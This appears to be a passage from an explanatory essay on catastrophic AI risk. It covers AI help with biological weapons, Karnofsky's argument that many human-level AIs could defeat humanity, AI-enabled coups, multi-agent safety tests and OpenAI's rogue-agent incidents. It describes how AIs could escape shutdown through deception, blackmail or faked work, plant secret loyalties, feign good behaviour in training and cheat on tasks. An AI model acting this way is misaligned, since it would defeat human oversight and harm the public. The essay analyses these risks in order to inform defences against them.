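*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half could use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

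| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn some laboratory techniques more easily by watching someone do them.

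So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success on the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Still, the results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give beginners like these a very large benefit. The results are weaker evidence about a real attacker, who would have to find the equipment and materials that the researchers supplied, but might also work for longer than eight weeks and use a better model.

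The result partly supports the objection that biology depends on hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. But more than half the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, though this was thought to depend heavily on such skill. Later tasks posed harder obstacles, and there the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of knowledge, which better models could correct.

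### What the virology test measures

AI models have outscored experts on written tests for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped create, covers practical problems in the virus laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. Experts average about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tested Astra before its November release and found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a "distinct step change". The scores exclude questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what the public can get from it.

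The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to complete an attack. According to the report, 172 of the test's 279 questions require images, so a text-only version covers fewer than half of them.

Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for high VCT scores. These models did about twice as well as expert virologists on that test, but made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already asked whether such tests capture the difficulty of making a weapon. The VCT's questions come from experts, who know which details matter. Novices may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, people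 who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their work.

### Where the newest models stand

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two biological thresholds. The lower one covers helping people with basic training make a known kind of weapon, and the higher one covers new kinds. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological.

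| Threshold | What the AI could do | Company's judgement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Meaningfully help people with basic training to create known threats | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are at this level |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable experts to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are below it |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known weapon and use it | Treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it |
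| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are below it |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports OpenAI's ratings. The same two models are at the Critical level for hacking.

A company may place a model at the lower threshold without having shown that it can help a novice. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, and applies the safeguards anyway. OpenAI did the same in 2025 for a product that could operate a web browser. Its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, states that the company had no definitive evidence of meaningful help but would treat the product as High. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the date on which a company activates its safeguards a poor guide to when the danger begins.

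The evidence on the higher threshold comes mostly from experts. When biologists worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios, their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. AI seems to have largely closed the gap between trained biologists in this exercise, but that gap is much smaller than the one between a beginner and a biologist.

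Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely has new ideas, judges strategy poorly and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. OpenAI found something similar. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic scientists who used simple prompts to try to get new ideas for biological threats from Astra and found it weak at this.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, did better but remained below the threshold. Anthropic gave teams another 16-hour task, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the weaker Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have crossed the threshold. He doubts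 the method would detect a sudden change in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, also notes how heavily Anthropic relies on tests that need many people. Such tests are slow, and a company that releases a new model every few months has little time for them.

### Specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, the risk comes from AI models trained on protein or DNA sequences, which biologists use to predict what a molecule will do or to propose new ones. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using a model called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked. Evo doesn't have general intelligence, but its developers still left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution.

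Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues from cases like this that the first society-wide AI risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. On this view, a malicious expert needs only a model with powerful biological abilities. This is a strong argument against waiting for AGI before taking precautions, but it applies mainly to experts, because a beginner wouldn't know what to ask a design tool for or how to test its proposals.

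General models are starting to remove that limit. SecureBio asked Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that described them. A version of Astra without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Using only its own reasoning, it did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model.

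Specialised biology tools and chatbots therefore pose different risks now. A specialised tool can become more dangerous even if chatbots don't improve, and a better chatbot can help more people use existing tools. But the two may not stay separate, since companies also build life-science versions of their general models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) indicates that the company controls who may use one of these models.

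### Who would use it

Sceptics also say that the information is already public. Uplift trials account for this by giving the control group internet access, and the early trials suggest that the objection was right about the models of 2023. It is weaker now because a model can explain why a particular experiment failed, while a search engine only finds documents. The VCT tests this ability, and a beginner would otherwise need a colleague to provide it.

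Another objection is that very few people both want to kill on this scale and have the skill to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. The nerve gas it released on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the government's biodefence programme.

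These cases suggest that lack of skill has been the limit, so the objection loses force if AI spreads the skill. Suppose that 100,000 people could carry out an attack and one person in a million would want to. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.1, so there is probably none. If AI raised the number of people with the skill to ten million, the expected number of attackers would rise to ten, even if no one became more violent. Real people are not so uniform, and those who want to kill at random may be worse than average at long, careful projects.

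There is little evidence about real users. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that some of the users were state-backed research groups. The same research can serve medicine or weapons, so the cases don't establish what the users intended. But they show that people with laboratory skills that novices lack bring this kind of work to chatbots. Trials with beginners provide almost no evidence of how much AI helps trained scientists.

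Safeguards reduce the number of people who can get such help, but they also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Filters can also hide weaknesses in the model behind them. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's outside filters turned off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the filters had blocked every request throughout. But no company can apply filters to an open-weight model that someone else is running.

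### Millions of deaths

Most attempts would probably still end in failure or a small outbreak. A pandemic that killed millions is much less likely but plausible, because several have occurred naturally. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, and the World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths to the first two years of COVID-19.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once an AI could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, those risks add up to about 3% and 14%. Most of the experts expected AI to take years to match such a team, but o3 had apparently already done so. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders could together bring the yearly risk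 back down to 0.4%.

The higher figure may be too high. Before the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a benefit from AI that didn't appear. They could have made the same mistake about an epidemic. However, the epidemic forecast covered all attackers, including experts, and the models have improved since. Even a risk far below 1.5% a year would justify large precautions when millions of people could die.

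### Whether a pathogen could kill everyone

Causing human extinction is much harder than causing a pandemic. If a disease infected everyone on Earth and killed 99% of them, about 80 million people would survive. If it killed 99.99%, 800,000 would survive, still far more than the few thousand that many estimates suggest a population needs to recover. A real disease would not reach everyone, because some people live on remote islands or in isolated communities, and others would hide once they heard the news. Differences in people's immune systems could also help some of those infected survive. Natural diseases that kill quickly also tend to spread less, because their hosts have less time to infect others.

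People who take the extinction risk seriously answer that these protections come from experience with natural diseases. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, while a designer could aim for both spread and lethality and might release more than one pathogen. Survivors would also have to live through the collapse of farming, medicine and trade. Disease has contributed to the extinction of other species, including dozens of amphibian species killed by a fungus, though most of those species had small ranges and none could quarantine itself.

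The most worrying possibility may be mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Isolation would give less protection against an organism that could live in soil and destroy crops. The scientists thought that making one would take at least another decade, but extensive automated research could shorten that.

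Estimates of the risk differ widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a natural one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, biosecurity experts gave a median 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave 0.01%. Some of the gap arises because Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The rest is hard to resolve because there is no comparable past event.

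The argument that biological weapons could cause human extinction depends mostly on new organisms. Help with creating those falls under the higher thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic say their models have not reached. A novice with AI help could kill millions using a known pathogen, but that would be very unlikely to end humanity by itself. A hostile AI that used a pandemic to weaken humanity, as Sable does, would not need the disease to kill everyone, but it would need a way to defeat the survivors, which has little to do with biology.

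## Seizing power with many human-level AI systems

In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity by outnumbering us. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He grants that a superintelligence might win with weapons nobody has thought of, but argues that human-level AIs wouldn't need them. He asks what would happen if AIs worked together to defeat us, leaving aside whether they would want to.

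### How many copies a training run could pay for

Karnofsky's argument, like Davidson's takeoff model, relies on the fact that an AI takes far more computing power to train than to run. He based his estimate on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a guide to how much computing such an AI would need. He assumed the AI would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

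copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky estimated that training a human-level AI system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running each copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the amount of computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who worked at Google, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He considers this only a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

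The same chips could instead run fewer copies at higher speed. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and runs without breaks does as much thinking in one day as a person does in 30 eight-hour days.

Today's figures give a much smaller population. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable guess for 2026, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Running a model may also take less compute than he assumed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word or part of a word needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce it. Producing fifty a second takes 10¹³ operations per second. But a model that makes a hundred attempts at each problem and keeps the best one needs a hundred times as much compute.

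| | Operations for training | Operations per second for each copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's AI of about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 2026 training, Karnofsky's running cost | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |
| 2026 training, cheaper running | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ | 3.2 million |
| The same, with a hundred attempts at everything | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |

The 2026 rows could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and models use chips less efficiently when writing than when training. Even the most generous row gives a population about the size of the US armed forces, and these AIs still fail at many tasks that a good remote worker can do. So Karnofsky's argument doesn't yet apply to any one company's AIs. But if companies tripled their training computing power every year, the number of copies would grow a hundredfold in a little over four years.

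Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If one copy can't guide a laboratory experiment, a hundred million copies probably can't either, although they could try far more approaches. Large numbers help AIs mainly with work they can divide up, such as searching software for flaws or writing to millions of people.

### Getting past the off switch

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need at least one safe place to run, make plans and build equipment. He suggests several ways they could get one. They could use payment, deception or blackmail to get people to rent property and servers for them. They could break into their own company's systems and fake ordinary work while doing something else. If armies already used AIs to operate drones, the AIs might defend territory or make a deal with a government.

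He thinks a huge population could hide in a fairly small space, but the electricity it would need makes this difficult. A leading AI chip of 2024 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run ten copies by his estimate of the computing power each needs. A million copies would therefore need 100,000 chips, which draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. AIs could not hide such a building, so they would have to hide what its chips were doing. The plan therefore depends on the faked work and the human front men, which gives inspectors something to look for.

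Building only a few AIs might not remove the danger. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares a world full of unused computing power to dry tinder. A single escaped AI could break into some servers, copy itself, and earn money to rent more, so hacking would be the most important ability in that world.

### How much advantage an AI needs

In the usual takeover scenario, an AI needs a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) proposed a lower threshold, which he called a major strategic advantage. An AI has this advantage if it could cause a global catastrophe that killed at least ten million people, even if humanity then defeated it.

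An AI could reach either level without being superhuman at everything. Sotala looked for "crucial capabilities" that could do great damage by themselves, and concentrated on manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI would need more skill to do such damage in a world with better defences, and less if people gave it control of weapons. A given skill in biology is less dangerous where the world can detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine quickly. A person who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, and so could an AI that someone put in charge of one.

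Rivalry could also make AIs attempt takeovers early, leading to what Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs". Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 40% chance after another year of preparation, but there is an 80% chance that a rival AI will strike first. If it waits, its chance is 20% of 40%, or 8%, so it does better to act now. Its attempt will probably fail and might kill millions of people.

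This complicates the single-attempt argument, which relies on a patient AI that behaves well until it can win. A world with many competing AIs would probably get earlier warnings, but some of those warnings might themselves be catastrophes. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate, causing a later AI project to go even worse. In the Sienickis' formula, that would reduce Q, humanity's chance of avoiding a permanent disaster after a catastrophe.

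### Whether one actor could get far enough ahead

A large population of AIs doesn't let one company or country dominate if its rivals have populations of similar size. People who expect a gradual takeoff often conclude that nobody will gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed, as Paul Christiano expected, that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world.

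Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the past three centuries, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those thirty years, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough. He considered leads of that length fairly common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. England failed to keep its early industrial methods secret because they had spread throughout its economy, but an AI company with patient investors might keep its discoveries to itself for years.

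He later decided that this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a company is 300 discoveries ahead of a rival that makes 100 a year, which is a lead of three years. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rival can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. Both the lead time the company needs and the lead time it has shrink to a tenth.

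A company can escape this problem if its own research produces much of the acceleration and it keeps the results private. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff of several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He still thought such an advantage was more likely than in the past, because spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does.

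These conditions are more plausible in 2026 than when he wrote, because AI now seems to be speeding up research inside at least one leading company. But rivals are still only months behind, and a lead of a few months would be enough only at the fast end of Kokotajlo's range.

Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company, probably one its own AIs had already taken over, gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting a war.

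### When people give the orders

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could help the owner seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike, but an AI workforce could replace them.

Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AIs do most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance of it staying secret is about 90%.

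Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. A company might replace its engineers with AIs that do whatever its chief executive asks.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive could order the company's AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, an army might buy robots that had passed every test but would obey the executive in a coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
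- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the best AI for hacking, strategy or weapons design to themselves.

Each factor makes the others more likely. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else knew how to detect.

A coup could succeed before an army is fully automated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, when they could keep other forces from intervening. The plotters might hack an army's robots or secretly build their own. They might even do without robots. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could have it tell those officers that the coup had already succeeded and that resistance was pointless.

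This argument assumes more capable AI than Karnofsky's does. Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields needed to seize power, uses no more computing than a human brain would need for the same work, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. It estimates that a company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computing it takes to match a brain, with estimates running from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Both ends of the range imply the same total computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. An AI can also work almost five times as many hours a year as an American employee.

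Such an AI would be superhuman at politics and war, but wouldn't have to be at practically everything. Some parts of the plan might need less ability. To remove a reluctant official from the chain of command, an AI only has to do that official's job adequately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI research by AIs to make many of the necessary abilities appear at around the same time, which would give a country little warning. Their argument doesn't depend on such a sudden jump in abilities, though.

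A coup without mass deaths could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever reverse it. A dictator with a loyal AI workforce wouldn't need to keep human supporters happy and could use AIs to stay in power indefinitely. If the coup took place in the country with the best AI, the coup's leaders might extend their control to the rest of the world. Misaligned AIs could also help with a coup and then take power from leaders who had wrongly believed the AIs served them.

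### Making a coup harder

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help anyone plot a coup. Developers would train AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, break into company systems or plant secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers and divide control of it so that no one person commanded enough to seize power. Independent auditors would check the models, their training data and the code that trained them for secret loyalties. Companies would need security that worked even against their own executives, which would include keeping a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal later tampering.

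They also want more people, including legislators from all major parties, to know what the strongest AIs can do and who is using them. This conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. As a compromise, they suggest sharing abilities such as hacking only with several trusted groups, and sharing the ability to give strategic advice much more widely. Anthropic and OpenAI have given their best hacking models to selected organisations, which broadly fits this advice. But these limited releases don't restrict what the companies' own leaders could do with stronger, unreleased models.

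A single national AI project might protect its models better from theft and face less pressure to race. But it would leave the country with one AI supplier and nobody outside the project able to check its work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would avoid such a project unless other risks made it necessary.

The weakness of these safeguards is that the people they should restrain are often the ones who could remove them. The three researchers accept this, but think many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Nobody yet knows who would be in a position to stage such a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to support strong rules now, though that reason will weaken for anyone who gains a clear lead.

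### Whether the AIs would act together

Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs cooperating against people, and copies of one model might not. They have the same weights but may have different instructions, and each sees only its own part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude models that behave well alone also behave well in teams. None of the agents had a hostile goal.

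In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and discharged everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. In another task, they built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

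| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent, sepsis task | Same comparison, news task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

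The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different job. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on that task, but much less of it on the news task.

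Letting the agents chat in groups and review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

These results count against the idea that identical AIs will automatically act as one, since the teams often failed to protect a goal that every member knew about. But AIs that wanted to seize power could appoint a leader too, and the experiments suggest that clear authority helps a group of agents pursue a shared goal. Keeping the plot secret would be harder. If each copy had only a one in 10,000 chance of alerting a person, at least one of 100,000 copies would almost certainly do so.

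AIs from different companies might also take humanity's side. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies doesn't help if all their AIs have goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate with one another. That is more likely if alignment fails for the same reason at every company. Suppose five companies' AIs each have a 20% chance of wanting to overthrow humanity. If those chances are independent, all five will want to in about one case in 3,000. If a shared training method causes the problem, it could be one case in five. Companies use similar methods and data, so the risks are probably far from independent. Even so, AIs with different hostile goals would have reason to distrust one another, and some might do better by making a deal with people.

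### OpenAI's incidents as warning shots

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company called two of them "critical".

These incidents are warning shots about companies' ability to control their agents. The agents acted in the outside world in ways their developers hadn't intended, and the harm was small enough for people to recover and learn from it. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AIs want to overthrow anyone. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies blamed much of the trouble on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. Karnofsky expected scattered incidents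 before a takeover, and thought they wouldn't stop people from using AI. But we would see much the same incidents if agents only cheat when they get stuck, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

As with the July break-in, outsiders learned of some cases late. OpenAI disclosed one case, in which agents took over a German-language wiki, only after outside researchers had documented it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI withheld it because it resembled cases the company had already shared. That is a poor reason to withhold a case, because repeated failures show how widespread a problem is and whether attempts to fix it have worked.

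OpenAI has since begun to publish cases under a new voluntary framework, starting with the six that Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Later incidents may also be harder to understand. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, so investigators may know what an agent did but not whether it was cheating on a task or pursuing a goal of its own.

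## Gradual loss of human influence

Karnofsky's AIs and the plotters in Forethought's report seize power on purpose. Humanity might also lose its influence without anyone planning to take it, as companies, governments and individuals hand more and more tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. There might be no clear moment when humans lose control.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

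In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong. He thought the usual picture of a malicious AI surprising its makers was unlikely unless AI progress was very fast.

In the scenario Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI gets steadily better at achieving goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can use trial and error to find the message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not to find out whether electing her would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Institutions that rely on AI would therefore improve their numbers while drifting away from the goals those numbers were supposed to represent. A police force that wants fewer complaints might hide its failures and intimidate the people who complain. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they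 have some effect on the world.

Christiano expects people to notice such problems and fix them for a while, by choosing better measures or banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct without AI, and that AI also pursues something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. If two economies start equal and one grows 3% a year and the other 10%, the faster one is nearly four times as large after twenty years. Most people really would be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

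"Going out with a bang" adds AIs that want influence for themselves, though Christiano didn't know how often training would produce them. Such AIs have a reason to score well in training, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. They would be helpful for as long as that gained them influence. At some point society would depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off that failure. Christiano also describes a version with no destruction, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

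His point about warning shots is a problem for anyone who relies on them, because if people deal well with small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to convince them that expensive precautions are necessary.

### Why institutions serve people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on "gradual disempowerment", argues that steady improvements in AI could permanently end human control of society, even if no AI seeks power. People control institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they could not function without human participation, and AI weakens that dependence.

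Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what those workers want to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps human staff loses business to competitors that use AI. As wages fall, more of the economy may produce things for companies and AI systems instead of ordinary households.

Culture has also depended on people, who have had to invent, repeat and act on every belief and custom. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can write stories, spread ideas and keep people company without depending on anyone's welfare, so ideas that harm people could last much longer.

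A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers have a reason to build schools and hospitals when their revenue comes from skilled workers, but they can manage without either when it comes from gold mines near a port, as one reader pointed out in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post by Jan Kulveit. AI could likewise provide revenue that doesn't depend on skilled workers, leaving rulers with less reason to provide these services. It could also do much of the governing, with politicians nominally in charge but dependent on AI for advice about which laws to pass and even what existing laws mean.

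Trouble in one area can make the others worse. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and persuasion. Voters whose news and conversation come from AI may accept weaker protections, and weaker protections let companies replace people faster.

### From lost jobs to a weaker vote

The table below shows an invented country that taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 20%. AI then replaces most of its workers and doubles its total income. In the last column, the owners of capital have persuaded the government to cut the tax rate on capital income to 12%.

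| | Before AI | After AI replaces most workers | After the tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 180 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 | 21.6 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 42 | 27.6 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% | 22% |

Before AI, a general strike would stop most production and threaten the government's main source of revenue. Afterwards, machines would keep producing during a strike, which would cost the country about a tenth of its income and the government a seventh of its revenue.

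Nobody has lost the right to vote, and the country can easily afford to look after everyone. Raising the tax on capital from 20% to 27% could replace all the lost take-home pay and keep public services as they were. But the owners have a strong reason to prevent this. They can threaten to move their data centres abroad, pay for election campaigns, or influence the AI services that tell voters about politics. If they win the tax cut instead, the government still collects more than it did before AI, so it can survive without restoring anyone's income. Voters can replace it at the next election, but the new government will face the same owners, and voters can no longer back up their demands with a strike.

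### Whether the owners would lose control too

The owners in this example are still people, so the country has become more unequal but remains under human control. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that human wages may disappear, but argues that people own the companies and data centres, so all income goes to people if AIs earn no wages. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He also argues that people would remain the main buyers of culture, and that most would not pay for ideas that harmed them.

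Davidson doubts that competition would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies if truthful AI advisers warned them in advance. He argues that they could probably reach an agreement because there are so few of them. He thinks everyone could lose power even if developers solve alignment, but that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

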